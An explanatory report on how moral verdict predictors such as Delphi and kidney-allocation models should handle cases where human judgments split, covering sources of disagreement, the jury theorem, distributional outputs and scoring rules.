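# What a moral verdict predictor should output when human judgment is split

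## What a moral verdict predictor is and how human verdicts divide

A moral verdict predictor is a model trained on a set of cases and people's verdicts on them to predict how people would judge a new case. A verdict is one person's judgment of one case, such as "wrong", "acceptable" or "patient A should get the kidney". Researchers have built or proposed such models for unavoidable self-driving car collisions, the delivery of donated food and the matching of kidney donors with patients. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) surveys these uses. The researchers mostly want software that makes or supports such choices to follow the values of the people affected.

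Delphi is a general-purpose moral verdict predictor. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of them made by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. A user types in a situation, a statement or a question, and Delphi returns either a yes or no with a short explanation or a brief free-form judgment. The output is "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". Each judgment belongs to one of three classes: positive, negative and "discretionary", which means that the decision is up to the individual. The discretionary label is itself a verdict on the action, and everybody could agree on it, so it doesn't show that people are divided.

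Simpler predictors do the same job for one narrow kind of case. Where the question is always which of two patients should get a kidney, a standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each feature F of a patient (years of life gained, say) a weight β and adds up the weighted differences between patient A and patient B:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

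P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, and A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on the feature. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make a person's recorded choices most likely. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted a separate set of weights to each participant. The model outputs a probability, and a developer who wants a single verdict can report whichever patient has a probability above one half.

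### Three questions that one output can seem to answer

Suppose the output on some kidney case is simply "patient A". A reader could take this as the answer to any of three questions:

- What would most people say?
- How do people divide?
- Who ought to get the kidney?

A survey can answer the first two questions, at least for the population it samples. The third is about what the patients are owed, and philosophers disagree about how much, if at all, a count of verdicts helps answer it.

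The questions are easy to confuse because verdict data are worded like answers to the third. Boerstler and colleagues asked their participants who *should* get the kidney, not whom they would give it to. A model trained on such answers learns to predict what people say, but its output is worded like a verdict of its own. Delphi is a clear example. In the yes/no part of its training, the label recorded whether general society agrees or disagrees with a statement, which is the first question, but the output "it's wrong" reads like an answer to the third. Jiang and colleagues state that they designed Delphi to predict descriptive judgments and not to prescribe a "moral truth", and they released their data without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it. Users can't tell this from the output alone.

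The second question simply drops out. From "patient A" alone, nobody can tell whether people were nearly unanimous or nearly even.

### A kidney case that divides people

Two cases from the kidney study of Boerstler and colleagues show how much can be lost. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the one available kidney.

| | Divided case, patient A | Divided case, patient B | Near-unanimous case, patient A | Near-unanimous case, patient B |
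| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese | normal | overweight |
| Share of answers | 52.9% | 47.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The patients differ on all five features in both cases, so the number of differences does not explain why only one case divides people. In the near-unanimous case, every feature except working hours favors patient A. In the divided case, patient B would gain twice as many years of life and could work twice as many hours, while patient A has someone to look after and has waited longer. A predictor that gives only one verdict would return "patient A" for both cases.

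The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. Participants saw the same pair twice in each session, over as many as ten sessions. A figure of 52.9% could come from a group in which 53 people in 100 always choose A and the rest always choose B, or from one in which everybody wavers and picks A slightly more than half the time. The actual group falls between these extremes, since on average a participant gave their own more frequent answer to this case 86.4% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues caution that patient A might seem the dominant choice in the pooled answers, but that the wavering makes it difficult to be certain.

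### Four sources of a split

A split case is one on which human verdicts disagree, for whatever reason. Different answers can end up in the record in at least four ways.

The most obvious is disagreement: different people hold different verdicts on the same case. When Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney choices, they found that people gave the same features different weight and also combined them differently. Some cut the list down to the few features they cared about, others awarded points, and ten of the 20 used cut-offs or other non-linear rules (so that a feature might matter only beyond a certain level). The Bradley–Terry formula shows how little it takes. Imagine someone who puts a weight of 0.1 on each year of life gained, 0.5 on each dependent and 0.4 on each year of waiting, and ignores the rest. For the divided case the sum is −1.0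 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of choosing patient A. Halve the weight on waiting and the sum is −0.1, and patient B is now slightly more likely. (The weights are invented for illustration.)

Instability occurs when the same person gives different verdicts on the same case on different occasions. In a larger kidney study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that, on average, they changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. A person may change their verdict because they reconsidered, as four of the 20 interviewees did during a single conversation, or just because they were tired. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that a model should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. That is reasonable but hard to do, because a record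 of choices alone doesn't show why a verdict changed.

Another case is indecision, where a person declines to favour either option. Most surveys do not allow this. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin.

| | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
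| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When offered a coin flip, people chose it in about 30% of answers. The less popular patient's share was 8.0% with that option and 16.6% without it, so some of the apparent disagreement in a forced choice probably comes from people who would rather not choose. Apparent consensus can also hide indecision. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients differed only in having three or four drinks a week, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred the coin if it was offered. The kidney study behind the 52.9% figure offered no coin, so nobody knows how many of its answers, on either side, were reluctant. Six of the 20 interviewees voiced uncertainty or low confidence in their judgments, but that is not quite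 the same as reluctance, since a person can be unsure and still favour one patient.

The last source is recording error, in which the recorded answer is not the one the person meant to give. Someone might misread the screen or click on the wrong patient. Boerstler and colleagues guarded against this with a window that named the chosen patient and asked for confirmation, and participants went back to change their answer in fewer than 2% of trials. This figure is only a rough guide to the error rate, because the window would not catch someone who misread the case and confirmed an answer based on that misreading. Errors at about that rate cannot produce a 47.1% minority, but they could easily produce the entire 0.8% minority in the near-unanimous case, which may therefore contain no real dissent.

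### Why indeterminacy is not a fifth source

Indeterminacy means that there is no fact about which verdict is correct, which is different from there being a fact that nobody knows. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) illustrates the difference with two cases based on an example by Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. At a party, you may have promised Mary that you would vote for her, and you now learn that Fred's policies are much better. In the first case, you cannot remember whether you promised or only indicated support. There is a fact about what you did, but you no longer know it. In the second case, you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly sober enough to bind yourself nor clearly too drunk to do so. You know all the underlying facts, and they do not settle whether you made a promise. If you ought to vote for Mary only if you promised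 to, they do not settle how you ought to vote either.

Borderline cases of this sort are common. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a father watching his two-year-old in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31. Some philosophers hold that our words are too imprecise to fix a boundary, and others that morality itself is imprecise. A third group holds that there is an exact boundary which we cannot find, which would make the case one of ignorance, not of indeterminacy in the sense used here.

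The kidney case looks more like another of Williams's examples, in which you have one bag of goods to give and must choose between a charity for the homeless and a charity for the arts. You may know how much good each gift would do and still be stuck because, on his view, no fact fixes how much art outweighs one person's night of sleeping rough. Perhaps no fact fixes how many years of life gained outweigh an elderly dependent and two more years of waiting. This is contested, since the philosopher Ruth Chang does not count such comparisons as indeterminate, and the survey percentages do not settle the question.

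That is why indeterminacy should stay off the list of sources. Disagreement, instability, indecision and recording error happen to people or to records, and each makes recorded answers differ. Indeterminacy is a property of the question. It can be present without a split, since everyone in a survey might approve of a 31-second glance away even if the case is borderline. A split can also occur without indeterminacy. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) made this point about law by comparing it with history. Whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower is uncertain and controversial, but it does not seem to follow that the question has no right answer. Indeterminacy might help cause a split, since people who sense that nothing settles a case may answer arbitrarily or reach for the coin. But it then affects the data through instability, indecision or disagreement,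 and only those are visible there.

### Four possible outputs

A predictor can respond to a split case in four main ways. A point prediction gives a single verdict. A verdict distribution gives the share of people who hold each verdict. Abstention gives no verdict and may pass the case to a person. An indeterminacy flag states that the question has no determinate answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) supports both distributions and abstention. It recommends that language models used for ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and that designers make abstention a meaningful option that someone can later review.

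| Output | Wording for the divided kidney case | Question it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point prediction | "Patient A should get the kidney." | What most people would say, though it reads as a claim about what is right |
| Verdict distribution | "Patient A: 52.9%. Patient B: 47.1%." | How people divide |
| Abstention | "No verdict. Please refer this case to a person." | None of the three |
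| Indeterminacy flag | "There is no determinate answer to who should get the kidney." | What is right |

The distribution in the second row uses the study's shares of answers, which only roughly approximate shares of people. It also doesn't show how good the prediction is. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about what the verdict distribution is, which is separate from the split itself. One model might predict that people divide 53 to 47 because it has strong evidence for that split. Another might output the same numbers because it has no data on similar cases and defaults to roughly even odds. More data would change the first model's prediction little, but might shift the second's to 90% in favour of patient B.

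## The case for giving a single verdict

In the divided kidney case, a point prediction of "patient A" leaves out the 47.1% of answers that went to patient B. Developers have still built predictors that give a single verdict, and they have reasons for it. Delphi is the best documented example.

### How Delphi learned its verdicts

Delphi's design follows a 1951 proposal by John Rawls, who imagined presenting many moral cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgments. Nobody could do this on a large scale at the time. Jiang and colleagues say they took up the idea instead of programming in moral principles because software has trouble applying conflicting abstract rules, and because a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for their own views. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer version of the paper,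 adds that Rawls wanted to find what people share and strip away personal quirks and biases. If that is the aim, a single verdict is the natural output.

The training data, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines several existing datasets:

| Source | Entries | Where the label comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Chemistry | about 1,449,000 | A crowdworker's rule of thumb, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am" |
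| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Crowdworkers wrote one moral and one immoral action for each story |
| Social Bias Frames | about 28,000 | Whether an online post has offensive or lewd implications |
| ETHICS | about 21,000 | Crowdworkers who largely agreed with each other |

(Another 28,000 or so entries compare two situations, a use that Jiang and colleagues did not intend for Delphi.)

Templates turned this material into questions and answers. For example, one rule of thumb was "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". A script produced the opposite statement by replacing "kind" with "rude", and Delphi was supposed to agree with the first and disagree with the second. Other templates added context to an action or rephrased it as a question. The 1.7 million judgments therefore came from fewer separate acts of judging, since the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry became about 1.45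 million entries, or roughly five each.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a language model, Delphi, on these entries. They started with a version of T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that had extra training on common-sense questions. They report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples held back from training. GPT-4 matched 79.5%, and GPT-3 matched 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included sample answers. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how a current general model would do.

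The 92.8% also depends on the scoring method. It appears to be the average of two scores in the earlier version, 91.2% and 94.3%. For both, three crowdworkers rated whether each of Delphi's worded answers was plausible, and the majority decided. When Delphi had to choose the correct class out of three, its accuracy was 80.4%.

### Why the training data contains few splits

Delphi could score 92.8% because its data contains few cases that divide people 53 to 47. A score that high would be impossible on such cases.

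*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 scenarios that tests whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments. The researchers deliberately excluded ambiguous dilemmas, so they avoided subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For the short everyday scenarios, the part of ETHICS that Delphi uses, five people relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. For longer scenarios from Reddit, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

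The five-person filter is weaker than it sounds. If five people judged the divided kidney case and each answered like a random draw from the 52.9–47.1 split, at least four would agree about 38% of the time, and two out of five of those agreements would be on patient B. The instructions probably did more than the filter to keep split cases out, since they told workers to write about something clearly wrong and then about something not clearly wrong.

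Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which voters split roughly evenly, gave them no labels, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could be used to tell them apart from the clear ones. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. Those models date from 2019 and 2020, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses both ETHICS and the Norm Bank to test language models.

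Social Chemistry, which supplies most of Delphi's data, has a different gap. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues asked workers to write one to five rules of thumb about a situation. The rules for one situation can support different sides. For "punching a friend who stole from me", one rule condemns injuring people and another allows wanting revenge. But these are verdicts on different actions, and the workers had instructions not to write rules that merely invert one another. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used the Reddit part of the dataset and found that most situations had rules supporting only one side, so the researchers had to create the opposing rules themselves.

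In Social Chemistry, too, most rules have labels from only one person, because Forbes and colleagues collected several annotations for only a subset of them. Each worker also estimated how many people would agree with a rule, but that is one person's guess rather than a count, and Jiang and colleagues do not list it among the fields used to train Delphi.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They point out that "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" brings the norm against lying into conflict with the norm against hurting people one loves, and that such conflicts may have no conclusive resolution. They also report that only 137 workers took part in Social Chemistry, that 89% of them were white, and that almost all had lived in the United States for ten years or more. This affects Delphi's output, which calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there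 consider it unclean. The paper concludes that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

### Why accuracy rewards the most common verdict

Even with many divided cases in the data, the usual way of scoring a predictor would push it towards the most common verdict. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the output equals the label. Suppose that a share p of people choose patient A, that the label is the answer of one person picked at random, and that the model outputs "patient A" with probability q. The chance of a match is then

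q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) + q × (2p − 1)

If p is above one half, the probability of a match grows with q, so the best policy is to always answer "patient A" (q = 1). For the kidney case, that policy matches 52.9% of the time. A model that reproduced the split by answering A 52.9% of the time would match only 50.2% of the time. Accuracy therefore slightly penalises a model for varying its answers the way people do. Other scoring rules reward a model for reporting the split itself, as the next section explains.

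A predictor that gives a single answer can match at most 52.9% of the recorded answers, even if it knows everything about the population.

Majority labels hide this ceiling. If a researcher records only the most common answer, the label is "patient A" both for the divided case and for the case on which 99.2% of answers agreed. A model that returns "patient A" for both scores 100% against these labels. Training data can instead keep annotators' different answers to the same query, as Jiang and colleagues did for Delphi+, a retrained version of Delphi. A model can learn from such data that answers vary, but users won't see this if the model returns only its most probable answer.

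The majority label is unreliable on a close case. With three raters, the number that Jiang and colleagues used for most of their human evaluation, a case that divides people 52.9 to 47.1 would be labeled with the minority's answer, "patient B", about 46% of the time. It would take roughly 800 independent raters to bring that below 5%.

Jiang and colleagues defend accuracy anyway. They tested a variant of Delphi on difficult queries from the public demo, had five people judge each one, and reported unanimous and ambiguous cases separately. They consider accuracy a solid basis for finding the model that "best reflects average human judgement", especially in ambiguous cases. That standard is reasonable if the question is what most people would say, but it doesn't show that the most common verdict has any claim to be right. The best argument that it does is more than two centuries old.

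### Many judges who are each a little better than chance

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same chance of picking the correct answer, greater than one half, and the judges are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

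Under these assumptions, a predictor that reports the majority verdict reports the answer most likely to be correct. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if both answers are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, no other way of using the votes makes fewer errors.

This also works for close votes. Take 100 judges who are each right 60% of the time, and let 53 choose patient A and 47 choose patient B. If A is the right choice, then 53 judges were right and 47 were wrong, and the probability of exactly those votes is 0.6^53 × 0.4^47. (*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, from 2021, derives the general formula.) If B is the right choice, the probability is 0.4^53 × 0.6^47. Dividing the first by the second cancels most of the terms and leaves

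(0.6 / 0.4)^(53 − 47) = 1.5^6 ≈ 11.4

So the odds are about 11 to 1 that patient A is the right choice, a probability of 92%. Each of the 47 votes for B cancels one vote for A, so only the remaining six votes affect the odds. Yet a reader who saw only the 53–47 split might take it for a toss-up and conclude that nobody knows.

Competent judges should also be expected to split. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers the theorem from the position of someone who sees every vote. As the panel grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right and visible dissent becomes more likely, with both probabilities approaching one. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will disagree 91% of the time. Disagreement alone therefore does not prove that the majority is unreliable.

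### Do moral verdicts meet the conditions?

Independence is the easiest condition to break. If seven of the 53 people who chose patient A took their opinion from the same newspaper column, they count as one judge, so the vote is effectively 47 to 47 and the odds fall from 11 to 1 to even. Real respondents share upbringing, religion and news sources, and Delphi's respondents were mostly alike in race and country too. The kidney percentages also pool repeated answers from the same people, which are not independent.

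A majority can also be wrong because, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out, it follows the most widely available evidence, which may be misleading. For example, if only people who have been on dialysis appreciate what another two years of waiting is like, most respondents will underrate how bad it is, and asking more of them won't help.

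Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that judges' independence and competence are in tension. Roughly, judges can be independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as misleading evidence, but then we can no longer assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. They do defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones. This gives some support to a majority verdict, though it doesn't justify odds of 11 to 1.

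Competence matters even more, as the same 53–47 vote shows under different assumptions:

| Chance that each judge is right | Odds that patient A is the right choice | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 55% | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 51% | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 1 to 11.4 | 8% |

For a factual question, we could look up how often the judges were right in the past. Moral questions have no answer key, and we can't get one from the votes. We should expect a 53–47 vote for patient A if A is the right choice and people are right 53% of the time, but also if patient B is the right choice and people are right 47% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases by adding voters, so the belief that people do better than chance has to rest on something other than the votes.

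A close split among many voters can even count against the assumption. If 1,000 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, divided 530 to 470, the formula would give odds of about 37 billion to one for patient A. But such judges would almost never divide so evenly, because we would expect about 600 of them to vote for the same patient. The vote would be good evidence that the judges were not independent or were not right 60% of the time.

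Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is if we know nothing about the voters' competence. He finds that, on the face of it, majority rule will almost surely fail to be competent, and he takes this as a reason to look for evidence of competence or to give more weight to voters who reason better, while still counting everyone. Someone building a moral verdict predictor would then have to decide who reasons better about morality, which is the kind of value judgment that Jiang and colleagues hoped to avoid by learning from examples.

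Agreement between people who grew up far apart may be evidence that people do better than chance on moral questions. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked ten workers in India to relabel the short everyday scenarios, the majority verdict matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. This is decent evidence that people respond to something in common, but the scenarios were chosen because people agree on them. People who reliably judge whether it is wrong to kick a dog may be no better than chance at weighing ten years of life against an elderly dependent.

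The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. Disagreement alone doesn't rule out a correct answer, but if the kidney case is indeterminate, the 92% is not the probability of anything. Jiang and colleagues try to stay neutral on whether moral facts exist. They suggest that people who believe in moral facts can treat averaging many judgments like averaging many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average is often closer than a single guess. People who don't can treat the result as a first approximation of a morality that humans construct. The second reading keeps a use for the majority verdict but gives up the claim that the majority is probably correct. The first relies on an analogy with marbles, which can be counted to check the average, and moral verdicts have no comparable check.

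### Why someone might want one answer anyway

The practical argument for a single verdict is that some decisions can't be split, and it doesn't depend on the jury theorem. A hospital with one kidney must choose one patient, even if only 52.9% of people favor patient A. Jiang and colleagues adapted Delphi to detect hate speech, and a filter must either flag a post or leave it up. People also seem to want verdicts. The public typed more than four million queries into the Delphi demo, although many of those users were surely just curious or trying to make it say something absurd.

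Showing the split can also lead readers to conclude that both options are about equally good when they see "53% to 47%", but the percentages only count people. They don't measure the strength of people's reasons or how much is at stake. Smoking in enclosed spaces, an example that Jiang and colleagues use, was once normal in much of the world. Opinion has since turned against it in many places, and must have been about evenly divided at some point, though the smoke was no less harmful then.

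This argument supports giving an answer, but not necessarily the majority's answer. If a 47% share doesn't make patient B a nearly equal choice, then a 52.9% share doesn't make patient A the better one. The user's need for one answer justifies giving the most common verdict only if we also accept either the jury theorem, whose conditions are doubtful, or the more modest claim that when some people must be overruled, it is better to overrule 47 than 53.

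### What happens to the minority

That modest argument is fairly convincing for one kidney but much less so for a hundred. If a hundred pairs of patients like these came up and the hospital followed the point prediction each time, patient A would get the kidney in every pair, and the view expressed in nearly half of the answers would have no influence.

Jiang and colleagues reply that excluding some views is unavoidable, because nobody can represent every viewpoint at once. This is true of a large dataset on thousands of subjects, but it isn't a good defence of a point prediction on a question with two answers, where one extra number would represent the other side. Their own directions for future work include representing opinions as a distribution.

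They also answer the worry that Delphi might lock people into popular opinion (a related published critique is discussed in the section on giving no verdict). They note that the World Values Survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981, and that reporting the dominant views does not amount to endorsing them. But a survey report names its respondents' countries and usually gives the minority's share beside the majority's, information that a verdict of "It's wrong" leaves out.

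A developer who wants to keep the single verdict can partly fix this problem. "Most people in this survey would choose patient A" is still a point prediction, but it tells the reader that some people would not. The developer could also train on a narrower population, since Jiang and colleagues suggest that judgments from particular countries or languages would give different pictures of what people share. If a minority is concentrated in one community, a separate model for that community would show the minority's verdict. Separate models would probably help little in the kidney case, because participants sometimes changed their answers, so some of the 47.1% presumably came from people who usually chose patient A.

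## The case for reporting how verdicts are spread

The basic argument for reporting a verdict distribution is that it includes the minority view, which a single verdict leaves out. Anyone who needs one verdict can still get it from "patient A: 52.9%, patient B: 47.1%" by taking the larger share. But the shares have to be about right, and an ordinary classifier's output is ambiguous on split cases.

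### Predicting votes on real anecdotes

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) proposed that a model should predict the whole distribution of moral verdicts on a case. It followed a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that the differences between raters, which researchers had dismissed as noise, were a basic part of that task.

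The data come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote in the comments with set abbreviations, which a script extracted and counted. The result is 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments, posted between November 2018 and April 2019. Voters have five options:

| Label | Share of judgments (development set) |
| --- | --- |
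| The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
| Everybody is wrong | 4.8% |
| More info needed | 2.1% |

In one anecdote, the author told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven voters blamed the salesperson. The dataset records the number of votes for each label, so the training data distinguishes a 7–0 anecdote from a 4–3 one.

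"Nobody is wrong" is a verdict on the case, like Delphi's "discretionary" class. "More info" is closer to abstention, because the voter declines to judge until the author gives more detail. The kidney survey behind the 52.9% figure had no option equivalent to either.

The vote counts are only a rough measure of how a population's judgment is split. The median anecdote has eight judgments. If a population splits 53 to 47 and eight of its members vote, the larger side's recorded share has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, partly to keep the votes independent, but voters could still read other people's comments first.

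### What a predicted 0.5 can mean

Lourie and colleagues point out that when a classifier outputs 0.5 for "the author is wrong", this could mean an even chance that everybody would blame the author, or certainty that half of people would. This report calls the first model uncertainty and the second a split.

The ambiguity comes from the last step of most classifiers, which is called softmax. The network computes a score z for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

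p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged because the factor e^5 cancels. The probabilities can represent the share of people who give each verdict, but not how sure the model is about those shares.

Lourie and colleagues keep the scores but set α_j = e^(z_j) and use the α values as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density to every possible way of dividing people among the labels. The expected share for label j is α_j / Σ_k α_k, which is the softmax value. Adding 5 to every score now multiplies every α by about 148, which leaves the expected shares unchanged but concentrates the distribution much more tightly around them. The total of the α values therefore measures the model's confidence.

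With only two possible verdicts, the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b) and its variance is ab / ((a+b)²(a+b+1)). Here are three Beta distributions that a softmax would report identically, as 0.5:

| | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(50, 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected share for patient A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
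| Chance that two people agree | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Chance that ten people are unanimous | 77% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Expected share after 9 of 10 new verdicts favor A | 89% | 83% | 54% |

Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts about 81% of its probability on shares below 10% or above 90%. A model with this output predicts near-consensus but not its direction. Beta(1, 1) treats every share as equally likely. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its probability between 40% and 60%, so it confidently predicts that people are divided.

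The last row uses the standard updating rule, which adds the new verdicts for patient A to the first parameter and those for patient B to the second. Ten new verdicts change the first two predictions a lot and the third very little. A developer could show users how firm a prediction is by printing a range beside the share, such as "about half, probably between 40% and 60%" for Beta(50, 50). For Beta(1, 1), it would be accurate to print "no idea" instead.

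### Why one verdict per case is not enough

To train such a model, Lourie and colleagues replaced the usual loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) with one based on the probability of the observed vote counts. Suppose a case has N verdicts, of which Y_j went to label j, and let A be the sum of the α values. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the model, the loss is

−ln [ Γ(A) / Γ(N + A) × Π_j Γ(Y_j + α_j) / Γ(α_j) ]

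Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The change takes one line of code, but it needs the vote counts, not just the majority label.

It also needs more than one verdict per case. With N = 1, all three Beta distributions in the table give the observed verdict a probability of one half, so the loss is the same for each. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the problem with X-rays. A model must predict whether a broken bone needs a cast, and for a large group of scans it outputs 50%. Every case in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels come out 50–50 in both situations.

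A second, independent opinion on each scan would show whether the scans are ambiguous, because the two doctors will disagree about half the time if they are and never if each scan is clear.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model can use repeated labels to estimate how much of its uncertainty comes from the cases themselves. Their guarantee holds on average over all the cases that get the same prediction, so the estimate for a single kidney case could still be off. It also requires several independent labels per case, which they note some fields can't supply, because a health outcome happens only once per patient. For moral verdicts, a researcher can always ask another person. But many Social Chemistry rules have a single annotator, and for those, no change to the loss would have let Delphi distinguish a split in human judgment from its own uncertainty.

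### Scoring a predicted split

Accuracy is the wrong way to score these predictions, because it slightly favors a model that always gives the most common verdict. The alternative is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a scoring rule as a penalty S(P, y) that depends on the forecast P and on what actually happened, y. If the true distribution is Q, the forecaster's expected penalty is S(P, Q). The rule is proper if

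S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a higher one.

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Take a kidney case on which people divide 53 to 47, and let p be the predicted share for patient A. When someone picks A the log loss is −ln p, and when someone picks B it is −ln(1 − p), so the expected loss is

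−0.53 × ln p − 0.47 × ln(1 − p)

| Predicted share for patient A | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.249 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 2.17 | 0.461 |

Reporting 0.99 for patient A gives a high log loss because 47% of people pick patient B, and each of them adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Accuracy is the same for 0.53 and 0.99, since both become "patient A".

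Log loss heavily penalizes false confidence, but it barely rewards identifying which side of a close split is ahead. In the first two rows, reporting 0.53 beats reporting 0.50 by less than 0.002. A developer who cares about which side is ahead needs a very large test set.

Proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. In the kidney case, 99.2% of responses favored patient A. Suppose one model predicts 100% and another predicts 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.008 against 0.016), but its expected log loss is infinite, against 0.12 for the second, because it gave zero probability to the answer in the other 0.8% of responses. Some or all of those responses may be misclicks, so log loss isn't obviously the better measure here.

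### How good could a model be?

A perfect forecast of the 53–47 case still has an expected log loss of 0.69, while the minimum for the near-unanimous case is about 0.05. A model's average loss therefore depends on how divided the test cases are, and a score such as 1.03 means little without the lowest possible score for comparison.

Lourie and colleagues estimate that minimum loss by imagining an oracle that knows the exact share of people who would pick each label, but not which individuals voted. The observed shares can differ from the true ones because small samples tend to look more unanimous than the population. Three people drawn from a 53–47 population will all agree about 25% of the time. So Lourie and colleagues fit a Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the anecdotes, use it to work out which true shares are plausible for each anecdote, and average the oracle's loss over those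 shares. In simulations where they knew the true minimum, the estimate was off by 0.1% to 1.1%.

On the test anecdotes, the estimated best possible cross-entropy (log loss averaged over the votes) was 0.742. The best model, a 2019 language model, RoBERTa, with the Dirichlet output, scored 1.030. Giving all five labels equal probability scores 1.609. A model that ignored the story and always predicted the forum's overall label shares would score roughly 1.13, based on the development-set shares above, though the exact figure depends on how much weight anecdotes with many votes get. So the best model of the time had learned something about individual stories, but not much.

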